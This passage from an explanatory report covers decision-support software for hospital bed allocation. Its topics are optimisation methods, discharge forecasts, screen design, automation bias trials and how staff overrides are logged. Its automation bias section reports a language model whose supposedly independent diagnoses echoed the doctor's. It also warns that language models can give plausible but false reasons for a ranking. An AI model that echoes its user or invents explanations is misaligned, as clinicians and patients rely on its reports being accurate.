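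A joint method produces one plan, but the bed manager needs a ranked list for each patient. To make that list, the software can assign the patient to each permitted bed in turn, solve again for everyone else, and rank the beds by the total for the whole hospital, lowest first. For patient 1, the total is 35 with bed 2 and 75 with bed 1, so bed 2 ranks first even though bed 1 is better for him.

Akbay and colleagues have a simpler way to find alternatives. If the first run leaves some requests unfilled, the software sets aside the beds it has already assigned, relaxes the ward preferences but keeps the clinical requirements, and runs again.

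Some hospitals, including Changi, also rank the patients. Suppose a hospital sorts patients into three tiers and assigns beds to one tier before starting the next. If patient 1 is in the top tier and patient 2 in the middle one, patient 1 gets bed 1, which saves 10 points on that patient's penalty but leaves patient 2 without a bed. The hospital would do better to guarantee each top-tier patient a safe bed within an acceptable time, and then choose the plan with the lowest total penalty among those that meet this guarantee.

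### Allowing for patients who have not arrived

Joint choice covers only patients already waiting. Look-ahead methods, such as the Monte Carlo tree search that Kettering's project tested, also account for patients who may arrive later.

A tree search of this kind starts with each bed the current patient could take. For each bed, it simulates the next few hours by repeatedly generating random arrivals and assigning them beds. After many runs, it compares the average total penalty for each starting bed. It spends most of its runs on the beds that look promising, because trying every possible future would take far too long.

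For example, suppose patient 1 is waiting now and patient 2 may arrive this afternoon. Giving patient 1 bed 1 carries a penalty of 10 now, plus 65 if patient 2 arrives and finds no bed. Giving him bed 2 carries a penalty of 20 now, plus 15 if patient 2 arrives and takes bed 1. If patient 2 arrives in 300 of 1,000 simulated afternoons, the average penalty is 29.5 for bed 1 and 24.5 for bed 2, so patient 1 should get bed 2. The average penalties are equal when patient 2 has a 20% chance of arriving. Below that, patient 1 should get bed 1, which suits him better.

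The example shows why Kettering's team found the greedy method easier to explain and chose it for the interface. A greedy tool can list the penalties for each bed, and a bed manager can check them against the ward. A tree search can give a real patient a worse bed because of simulated patients who may never appear.

The ranking can also change from one run to the next. If the true chance of patient 2 arriving is 22%, bed 2 is slightly better, but a tool that simulated only 100 afternoons would rank bed 1 first more than a quarter of the time. Simulating more afternoons reduces this problem but takes more computing. A bed manager who refreshed the screen and saw the order reverse would have good reason to distrust the tool.

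Better forecasts seem to help only modestly. In *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem*, Schäfer, Walther and colleagues (2023) used weather, dates and local events to predict emergency admissions at a large German hospital. Their forecasts had errors up to 17% smaller than historical averages did. Using these forecasts with a stronger search method improved the bed-assignment model's overall score by up to 3.3% on real hospital data. The score combines the interests of patients, nurses and doctors, so the improvement can't be converted into hours of waiting.

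### Uncertain length of stay

To plan ahead, software also needs to estimate when occupied beds will empty. Early models treated the length of every stay as known. Schäfer and colleagues give an example of why this fails. If a hospital admits and discharges 30% of its patients in a day and revises the expected stay of another 20%, the changes can affect half of all beds.

Discharge forecasts are a good guide to how many beds will come free, but a much weaker guide to whether a particular one, such as bed A, will. Bertsimas and Pauphilet trained a model on health records to estimate, at 6 a.m. each day, each patient's chance of leaving within the next 24 hours. When comparing a patient who left with one who stayed, the model gave the higher chance to the one who left about 81% of the time. For the day's total discharges, the typical error was 6%, because many individual errors cancel out.

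Software should therefore score an occupied bed by its average expected wait. Suppose the patient in bed A has an 80% chance of leaving in 3 hours and will otherwise stay an extra day, leaving 27 hours from now. The average wait is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 27, or 7.8 hours, and at 15 points an hour the penalty is 117. Using only the most likely discharge time would give a penalty of 45. Bed C ranks above A either way, but its lead is 87 points instead of 15, so the bed manager should be much less willing to wait for A.

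### When to hold a bed back

Sometimes it is best to keep an empty bed for a later patient who would need it more. This is worth doing when that patient is likely enough to arrive and would be harmed enough by not getting a bed.

The simplest method needs no forecast. Akbay and colleagues allow a penalty for using a bed with features the patient did not request, so a bed with heart monitoring tends to stay free for somebody who needs it. Their design can also use a forecast. If a ward has a bed now but will probably be full by morning, the software can rank every bed on that ward lower to steer the patient elsewhere.

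Holding a bed for one patient may leave another waiting. In an example from Schäfer and colleagues, a hospital reserves a bed for a man whose planned admission is on Friday, so a woman who has already arrived as an emergency waits in an overflow area, such as a hallway, until Saturday. They argue that planned patients typically don't accept arriving to find no bed, whereas emergency patients are more willing to wait. They may be right about what patients expect, but the emergency patient could easily be the sicker of the two. A hospital should discuss this trade-off openly before anyone builds it into the penalties.

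The opposite problem is deciding how long a patient should wait for the right bed when a less suitable one is free. Some hospitals set a fixed limit, such as four hours, after which the patient may be placed in the less suitable bed as an outlier. But the likely wait depends on the time of day. *Data-Driven Inpatient Bed Assignment* (Han, He and Oh, 2021) reports that emergency patients at a public hospital in Singapore waited more than eight hours on average if they asked for a bed at night, against about four hours if they asked in the early afternoon, because most discharges happened in the afternoon. Under a four-hour limit, a patient who asks at 11 a.m. has a good chance of getting the right bed by 3 p.m., but one who asks at 1 a.m. will probably wait until 5 a.m. and then get the same less suitable bed that was free at the start.

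Han and colleagues instead set target times and maximise the probability that every waiting patient meets their target, while limiting the number of outliers. They treat discharge times as independent, so they calculate this probability by multiplying the patients' individual chances. Suppose one plan gives two patients a 90% and a 50% chance of meeting their targets, and another gives them 70% and 68%. The first plan has the higher average, but the second is chosen because its product is about 48%, against 45% for the first. In simulations based on hospital data, with 571 beds and 50 types of patient, the method greatly outperformed both fixed waiting limits and earlier discharges.

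### Assigning beds later at Massachusetts General

One of the few improvements measured on real wards came from changing when staff assigned beds, and bed managers still made the assignments. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, nurses used to start the day by assigning a bed to every patient due for surgery. Some of these beds then stood empty while their patients were still in the operating theatre and other patients were ready to move. Braaksma, Copenhaver and colleagues found in *Evaluation and Implementation of a Just-In-Time Bed-Assignment Strategy to Reduce Wait Times* that beds on twelve surgical units stood idle in this way for 11,181 hours in 2015.

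The hospital switched to a just-in-time rule, which assigns only beds that are already empty, and only to patients who are ready to move. A tool that followed this rule strictly would leave bed A off the influenza patient's list until its occupant had left.

Braaksma and colleagues compared waits on four surgical floors from July 2016 to January 2017 with waits in the 11 weeks after the change, from late February to mid-May 2017. They measured each wait from when the patient was medically ready until the assigned bed was clean. For weekday requests, the mean wait fell from 4.33 to 3.25 hours, a drop of 25.0% (99% confidence interval 3.7% to 40.9%). It fell from 3.66 to 2.45 hours for patients from the emergency department, and from 2.36 to 1.48 hours for patients from the surgical recovery unit.

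The drop can't be attributed entirely to the just-in-time rule. The hospital began pooling floors with similar specialties on the same day the rule began, so more patients were eligible for each bed. Four weeks earlier, it had started keeping short-stay surgical patients in the recovery unit overnight unless they needed a ward bed, which freed beds on the floors. The study also had no comparison wards, and the two periods covered different seasons.

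The team's simulation helps separate the effects of the three changes. It predicted a 13.3% fall in the mean wait from the just-in-time rule alone, 14.6% with pooling added and 17.2% with all three changes. Keeping short-stay patients in the recovery unit did not reduce the overall mean wait by itself. This suggests the just-in-time rule mattered most, although the simulation badly underestimated the gain for emergency patients, predicting a 6.8% fall when the actual fall was 32.9%.

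Some groups gained, but the mean wait for short-stay patients who still went to a floor rose from 2.83 to 5.29 hours. Some of this increase was probably deliberate, because staff kept more of these patients in the recovery unit overnight for monitoring.

Staff also applied the rule less strictly than planned. The records did not always show in real time when a patient was medically ready, so bed managers started looking for a bed as soon as the patient reached the recovery unit. Even so, the time beds stood empty for patients who were not ready fell by about half, from 38.8 to 19.0 hours per weekday. A hospital that wants software to apply such a rule will first need reliable records of when patients are ready.

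Just-in-time assignment can conflict with holding beds back. Braaksma and colleagues warn that in the hospital's medical department, where the sickest patients can go only to certain floors, less sick patients might fill those beds first. The rule would need changing to protect those beds for the sickest patients.

### Gains from optimisation in simulations

Optimisation software has had few live trials. Bertsimas and Pauphilet cite one at a 130-bed community hospital, where boarding time fell by half over 18 days. They also report that the Mount Sinai method cut the time from an emergency request to a bed assignment by 23%. The community hospital's method also moved patients between wards during their stay, and Han and colleagues point out that this may add to staff workload.

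Bertsimas and Pauphilet tested their own method on 2019 data from an academic medical centre with nearly 600 beds. Every two hours, the software assigns beds to waiting patients, based on expected movements until 6 a.m. and the beds the hospital will need over the coming week. It plans for the worst case within a range around the forecast, which is called robust optimisation. A typical run took less than a second. An earlier German model that they cite needed more than 12 hours to find an exact solution for 96 beds.

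They compared the software's placements with what the hospital had actually done, in simulations that lasted from one to seven days:

| Average change | One-day simulations | Seven-day simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, unscheduled patients | −20% | −35% |
| Waits, scheduled patients | −11% | −18% |
| Off-service placements | −6% | −24% |

The seven-day figures are the published paper's main results. Readers may still come across figures from an earlier draft, which showed larger cuts in waiting.

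The 18% cut is the least certain figure. The simulation assumed that surgical patients could move within two hours of getting a bed, but many need longer to recover from the anaesthetic. The comparison also kept each patient's historical discharge time and assumed that staff followed every recommendation.

In the one-day simulations, about 38% of unscheduled patients had a better outcome under the software than in reality, and about 20% had a worse one. The patients who did worse are like patient 1, who goes to his second-best bed so that somebody else can have a bed at all.

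Bertsimas and Pauphilet also simulated staff who followed only some of the recommendations. When staff followed 20% of them, the hospital still got about 70% of the reduction in off-service placements, but waits fell by only about 7%. Waits improved almost in proportion to the share of recommendations followed.

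## Showing the list so that the bed manager can judge it

If the screen shows only "1. Bed C, 2. Bed A", the bed manager can follow or ignore the order but can't check it. She also needs the facts behind each suggestion, short enough to read between phone calls.

### What the screen needs to show

The influenza patient from the previous section needs isolation and piped oxygen. At 14:00, her list might look like this:

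| Suggested bed | Ready | Preference it fails | Source and age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: surgical single room | Now | Wrong specialty | Cleaner reported the bed ready at 13:40 |
| A: respiratory single room | 17:00 today (80% chance), otherwise 17:00 tomorrow | Long wait | Discharge estimate made at 09:10 |

| Excluded bed | Rule |
|---|---|
| B: shared respiratory bay | Patient needs isolation (suspected influenza, test result pending) |
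| D: medical single room | No piped oxygen, according to an equipment register last checked in March |

"Ready" should mean that the bed is both empty and clean. *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System* describes a Taiwanese system in which cleaners report online when they finish a bed, so that the operator can then assign it. For an occupied bed, the screen should show the chance of discharge as well as the expected time, because "17:00" alone makes the discharge look certain.

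Showing the failed preferences matters because a poor match is easy to miss. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* points out that hospitals can easily count free and occupied beds, but the count does not show whether a patient is with the team that suits her best. Without the third column, the bed manager could not tell from the list that bed C does not meet every preference.

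Old data can make a suggestion useless. Suppose a hospital has 40 empty beds and fills 12 an hour. If the data are 20 minutes old, about four of those beds already have a patient, so roughly one suggestion in ten will fail. Each fact needs its own timestamp, because a single "last updated" line for the whole screen could hide the fact that a discharge estimate was made early that morning.

Some entries are assumptions, and the bed manager should be able to see and correct them. For example, the software in *Decision support for hospital bed management* plans with adjustable estimates of length of stay. One assumption in this list is that the patient has influenza. If her test is negative, she may no longer need isolation, and bed B could become an option again.

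Staffing belongs on the list too, especially where no placement rule covers it. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced care pathway planning and scheduling system*, people ranked possible functions for a related kind of software, and a check for expected staff shortages came top in one category. On a bed list, this could be a brief note that the surgical ward is one nurse short tonight.

Showing the excluded beds lets the bed manager catch mistakes in the rules and data. If she knows that engineers installed oxygen in D last week, she can see why the software excluded it. A large hospital can't list every excluded bed, but it can group them by rule and start with the empty beds that fail only one rule.

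### The screens at Changi and Kettering

Before Changi General Hospital introduced its tool, bed managers clicked "Book" and typed in the bed they had chosen. They can now click "Bed Suggestion" first. The software then fetches current data on requests and beds and shows each proposed placement with the choices "Approve" and "Reject".

Fetching data on demand keeps the suggestions up to date if the calculation is quick. The prototype produced several suggestions in under ten seconds, but Oh and colleagues found the live version slower than expected because it needed much more memory than in testing. The supplier had to change the system's configuration.

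Oh and colleagues describe the two buttons but do not mention reasons, data ages or excluded beds. The tool proposes only one bed per patient, so a bed manager who rejects the proposal has to search manually. On a busy night, that gives the manager an incentive to approve a mediocre suggestion. All ten staff in the hospital's 2022 survey said they always try the tool before assigning beds by hand, and nine found it easy to use. Those answers show that staff accept the tool, but not how often they approve a bad placement.

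Kettering's prototype ranked and explained its options, and staff could try it with invented patients who had different needs, according to NHS England. This is a good way to learn where a tool goes wrong before relying on it. At the project's halfway point, Faculty's data scientist demonstrated the method on a hospital with four beds in two wards, HTN reported. Anyone can check a suggestion at that size. The published accounts do not give the wording of the explanations, so it is hard to tell how well the explanations would work for a full hospital.

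### One suggestion or several

A list of suggestions takes longer to read than a single one, but it makes the first suggestion easier to reject, and the closest evidence, from prescribing, suggests that people do reject it. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 American doctors two written cases with an existing treatment plan. Doctors chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one, and in 62% when they saw two or more. An influential older experiment found the opposite, with the share falling from 47% to 28%.

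Offering more than two alternatives made no further difference. In a case about an opioid, 55% of doctors switched when shown two alternatives, 59% with three and 55% with four. If doctors had clicked at random, 67%, 75% and 80% would have switched, so random clicking does not explain the result well.

The alternatives were all reasonable and similar in merit, so the trial can't show whether doctors chose better. Listing more beds would probably make the bed manager more willing to pass over the top suggestion, whether or not it was right. Showing two or three beds with reasons, and the rest behind a click, seems a sensible starting point.

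### Scores, reasons and near-ties

The previous section gave bed C 30 penalty points and bed A 45, before allowing for the uncertain discharge. These scores give the order, but the bed manager needs a description such as "Surgical ward, free now" to know what to check.

Scores also reflect somebody's judgement about what matters. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a pilot on choosing antidepressants, 22 physicians tried versions of a tool with fixed weights and with weights they could set. They changed their first choice in 16% of cases with fixed weights and in 33% with their own. One participant said that weighting outcomes was exactly what psychiatrists should be doing. Another preferred the fixed weights and questioned the point of the AI if doctors had to set the weights themselves. The researchers interviewed only three people, so these are examples of possible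 reactions.

Letting each bed manager set the weights would make placements depend on who was on shift. It is probably better to keep agreed penalties, show plain reasons first and make the points available to anyone who wants to check them.

Points are useful for spotting near-ties. At 15 points per hour of waiting, one point equals four minutes. If two beds scored 30 and 31, ranking them first and second would suggest a difference that the data can't support. Marking them as tied prompts the bed manager to use information that the software doesn't have, such as which nurse in charge is struggling.

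The argument for hiding near-ties is that a clear first choice lets the bed manager decide faster. If the margin for a tie is too wide, half the list will be tied and the ranking will be useless. A hospital could base the margin on the errors in its own forecasts. If discharge estimates are typically wrong by an hour, a 15-point margin makes sense when one of the beds is still occupied, but the margin should be much smaller when both beds are clean and empty.

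### Before or after the manager's own view

A bed manager who sees the list first may stop looking for anything better. If she chooses a bed first, she can compare her choice with the list, but she also has to do the work the software was meant to save her.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 doctors. Average diagnostic scores were 85% when doctors saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

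This does not settle the question for bed lists. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI did well on its own, so seeing its opinion early was mostly an advantage. The order could matter more when the first opinion is wrong.

The doctor's opinion also appeared to influence the AI, which was a language model. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, all three matched in 3% of cases. A rule-based bed tool avoids this problem if it does not use the bed manager's guess as an input.

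Having the bed manager choose a bed by hand for every patient would use up most of the time the system saves. A hospital could instead ask for the manager's choice before showing the list only for a small random sample of patients, or when a wrong placement would be most dangerous, such as for patients who need isolation.

### Explanations from rules and from language models

Software that applies written rules can record each test. When it excludes bed D, it stores the rule, the patient's need for oxygen and the register's entry for the bed. It can then use a template to turn that record into "Excluded: no piped oxygen". If the register is wrong, the message still gives the true cause of the exclusion, which lets the bed manager discover the error.

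If a language model is given only the patient's details and the final list, its explanation of the cause will be a guess. It might give a plausible but wrong reason, such as that D is unsuitable because the patient needs a respiratory ward, even though this hospital counts medical and respiratory wards as equally suitable for her. The bed manager would then think about specialties when the real problem was an old equipment register.

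Joint planning makes the order of the suggested beds harder to explain, because a patient's own penalties may not account for it. In the previous section's example, patient 1 gets his second-best bed so that patient 2 can have the only one she can use. The software can still explain this from its own calculation by comparing the two plans: "Bed 1 suits him better, but giving it to him would leave another patient without a bed."

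*Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system* describes an operating-room system that gives managers dashboards and summaries written by language models instead of showing them its underlying network of 222 connections. Summaries are easier to read, but a manager who sees only the summary can't tell whether it left out something important. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent text may also convey more confidence than the output deserves, though the studies it found did not test this.

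If a hospital uses a language model to reword reasons, it should give the model the recorded rule and data, check that the new sentence contains the same facts, and keep the original wording available in one click. Fixed sentences would be a simpler solution for a few dozen placement rules.

### Automation bias

The main danger at this stage is that the bed manager accepts a bad suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. In bed allocation, the manager might send a patient to an unsuitable bed or miss a better bed that the software left off the list.

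Training does not prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult the AI's advice. One group saw unaltered advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

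The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores appear to average all six cases, so the drop in the three with flawed advice was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, although it was optional.

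*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

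The difference by experience could be a problem for bed allocation because, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment, Kettering's partners hoped that software would help cover for expert bed managers on leave. If the same pattern holds for beds, the stand-ins who most need the suggestions will also be the least likely to notice a bad one.

Another trial, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), used a real model's mistakes. In it, 259 American clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using cases from a hospital's records. For conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's predictions. Each decision was whether to give a treatment, so random guessing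 would also be right 50% of the time.

Calling the software's output a "suggestion", or saying that a colleague wrote it, may do little to help the bed manager judge it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

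These experiments contained far more errors than a working tool should. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those, a doctor changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to correct with AI assistance. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still do more good than harm if its errors are rare and not especially dangerous.

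### What reduces the effect

The evidence for explanations, the usual remedy, is weak. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were 61.7% accurate, and adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that adding a language model's step-by-step reasoning did not undo the harm from its biased answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

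Reasons for suggesting a bed may work better than reasons for a diagnosis because they are easier to check. For example, a bed manager can phone the ward to ask whether the room has oxygen. The same review reports that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to verify, which supports showing short, checkable facts.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that did help. All 72 physicians, who had AI training, received six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each case from three other kinds of language model. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the signals together, so it can't show which one helped.

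A separate program could recheck each suggested bed on the list against the hard constraints and the latest data, then show a warning if anything failed. The warning would have to vary from case to case, because bed managers would soon stop noticing an amber light that was always on.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version that withheld the model's wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed. Withholding advice can evidently influence a decision too, so a bed tool that withholds a suggestion should give the reason.

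None of these trials made clinicians wait before accepting advice, so they offer no direct support for a forced delay. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, offers some indirect evidence. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed larger under pressure. More time might therefore make mistakes less severe but no less frequent. A compulsory pause on every placement would also slow the whole queue, so a hospital should test one before adopting it.

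### How far this applies to bed managers

The participants in these experiments were clinicians, most of them diagnosing or treating one patient at a time. Bed managers who are not clinicians, like those at Changi, may defer more readily to software on clinical questions, but they know the wards and probably spot practical errors that a doctor would miss.

Automation bias may be weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and their accuracy fell sharply.

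Many bad placements also get a second check on the ward, which a diagnosis may not get. If the software sends a man to a women's bay, the ward nurse will probably object within minutes. She has less reason to object if an outlier is sent to a permitted bed when a better one was available, because she can't see the beds the software passed over. That mistake could go unnoticed for the whole stay, and the list of excluded beds may be the only place to catch it.

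## Accepting, overriding and learning from overrides

A bed manager who rejects a suggestion may prefer another safe bed, may know that the software's data are wrong, or may want a bed that breaks a hard constraint. Changi's screen has one "Reject" button for all three cases. If the software records only the rejection, nobody can later tell which reason applied.

### What each override should require

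The influenza patient from the earlier examples, who needs isolation and piped oxygen, could prompt any of the three:

| What the bed manager does | Example | What the software should require |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses another safe bed | Takes respiratory room A over surgical room C | Nothing more |
| Corrects wrong data | Reports that room D now has piped oxygen | A correction at source, in the equipment register |
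| Chooses a bed that breaks a hard constraint | Puts the patient in shared bay B | A named authoriser, a reason and a review time |

When she chooses another safe bed, the software can log her choice and the list she saw without asking her anything. It could ask for a reason she can give in one tap, but she should be able to skip the question.

Corrections have to reach the record that contains the error. If a bed manager rejects a room because its oxygen outlet is broken, but nobody updates the equipment register, the next manager will get the same suggestion an hour later. The first manager may not have permission to edit the register, so the software should send her report to someone who can edit it.

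The system can act immediately on a report that rules a bed out, because if the report is wrong, the hospital only loses the use of that bed until somebody checks. A report that would bring an excluded bed back needs confirmation first, for example from a nurse who can look at the oxygen outlet in room D. Otherwise, reporting "wrong data" would be the easiest way to get around a hard constraint.

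A breach should be authorised by the person the hospital has named to waive that rule. The reason should explain why no safe bed was suitable. At the review time, such as 20:00 if the influenza test is due then, staff should either move the patient or renew the decision. A surge-only placement needs the same authorisation if the hospital has not yet declared the required level of pressure.

Requiring the same effort for all three causes problems whether that effort is high or low. If every override needs a form and a phone call to an authoriser, which together take five minutes, forty overrides would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, even if none of them broke a rule. A busy bed manager would then have good reason to approve a mediocre bed instead. If every override takes one click, breaking a rule is as easy as acting on a preference.

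Prescribing software offers some evidence on making some alerts harder to override than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital had an interception rate of 96.9%, compared with 54.2% for warnings. Of 52,146 reminders, only 517 led to an interception. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difficulty of overriding them may not explain the whole difference. The study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not have, and reminders for low-risk problems.

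### Overrides of clinical alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides most closely in medication alerts, which warn doctors about orders they are placing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked overrides against guidelines and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

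The type of alert accounts for part of that range. At least 63.4% of allergy overrides were appropriate in every study that assessed them, while the share of appropriate drug interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore mean bad alerts or bad decisions, and only a review of individual cases can show which. All five of the studies that examined harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

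*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss important alerts. A bed tool that kept suggesting rooms closed for repair could have the same effect.

Hospital-wide averages hide large differences between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that emergency staff overrode 3 of 75 instances (4%) of an alert about painkillers and patients' genes, while family and internal medicine staff overrode 523 of 1,008 (52%). A hospital should therefore break down bed overrides by ward and shift before it blames the tool or the staff.

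Some overrides postpone a decision rather than reject the suggestion. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 650 of these overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A bed manager who is waiting for a test result needs a similar "decide later" option, or the log will show her pause as a rejection.

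These rates do not transfer to bed allocation, because a medication alert interrupts a decision a doctor has already made, whereas a bed manager asks for a suggestion. Oh and colleagues do not report how often staff at Changi reject suggestions, which would be the obvious figure to use instead.

### When overrides help and when they harm

The strongest evidence on operational overrides comes from companies that blocked them at random. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can change them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. In each, the company randomly assigned groups of products to its usual process or to one that blocked the managers' changes.

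The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries over 15 days. It included only the half of overrides that the company's software predicted would do worst. Blocking these overrides raised profit on those products by 237%, although the managers' discounts had probably left little profit to begin with.

The second experiment ran for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Overall profit did not change significantly. But when Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit.

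The paper's explanation is that managers knew about fashion trends missing from the data, but set the same discount in every country even where demand differed. Similarly, a bed manager might know that a ward's only senior nurse has just gone home sick, but also habitually avoid that ward on nights when it is fully staffed.

An experiment at a car-parts retailer had similarly mixed results. Merchants' overrides reduced profit overall but did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, 2020). Human knowledge may have mattered more for these products because new products have little sales history. The hospital equivalent might be a newly opened ward, where the software has only a few weeks of data for estimating length of stay.

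Removing human judgement altogether can also make results worse. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. Analysts assigned cases by managers finished about 40% of them on time. For analysts assigned cases by an algorithm instead, the rate was about 5 percentage points lower. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, using knowledge that the agency's records did not contain. The trial did not test an algorithm that managers could override, which might have kept that knowledge in use.

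Court decisions also suggest who overrides well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Extra details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, improved a model's predictions of those judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for judges who did worse than the algorithm. The better judges apparently used information that the algorithm lacked.

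The review also covers a sentencing study in which race predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black people. Hospitals should check whether overrides more often send some groups, such as homeless patients or those with dementia, to less suitable wards.

The closest related case in a hospital is nurse assignment at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In its infusion centres, where outpatients receive drugs by drip, software suggests a nurse for each patient, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects the suggestion. A typical reason for rejecting one, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, is that a patient reacts unpredictably to an infusion and suddenly needs more care. The hospital's director of nursing for infusion services reports that, in the hospital's own survey, 75% of nurses found their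 assignments better paced after the software was introduced. The article does not report how often charge nurses reject suggestions.

The UCSF example suggests testing a bed override by asking whether the bed manager can name a relevant fact about the patient or ward that the software lacks. An override that fails this test may still be right, since experienced people can't always put their reasons into words. But a cluster of such overrides is worth discussing with the person who made them.

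### When the ward refuses the bed

A suggestion can also fail after the bed manager accepts it, because the ward may refuse the patient. *Clinician-Reported Consequences and Patient Outcomes in Disputed Emergency Department Admission Referrals* (Kayani, Azam and Emam, 2026) summarises the main study of this, by Shen and Lee (*BMJ Open Quality*, 2019). A large hospital in Singapore, with about 65,000 admissions in the baseline period, redefined its ward categories and told wards not to reject allocated beds arbitrarily. Wards then rejected 5% of allocations, down from 9%.

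The mean wait between the decision to admit an emergency patient and arrival on the ward also fell by 95 minutes, from 4 hours 18 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes. Each rejection added about 45 minutes to a patient's wait, so four fewer rejections per 100 allocations would save 180 minutes in total, or less than 2 minutes per patient. Most of the drop must have come from something else, such as the new ward categories, unless each rejection also delayed many other patients. The study had no concurrent comparison group, so it can't separate these effects.

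Kayani and colleagues also describe an Australian audit of 109 emergency patients whose admission request was first rejected by an inpatient team. Ninety-seven were eventually admitted, 66 of them under the first team contacted. Many of the rejections therefore delayed admission without changing which team took the patient. The audit concerned medical teams rather than beds. Clinicians also chose which cases to report, so the audit may not represent all refusals.

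A ward's refusal can still contain useful information. The nurse in charge may be the first to notice that a bed isn't clean or that the patient in the next one has an open wound. The hospital should let wards refuse when they can name such a fact, and the software should record the fact and who reported it. If the problem affects the whole ward, as a staff shortage does, the software should also stop suggesting its beds for other patients, who would otherwise be refused for the same reason.

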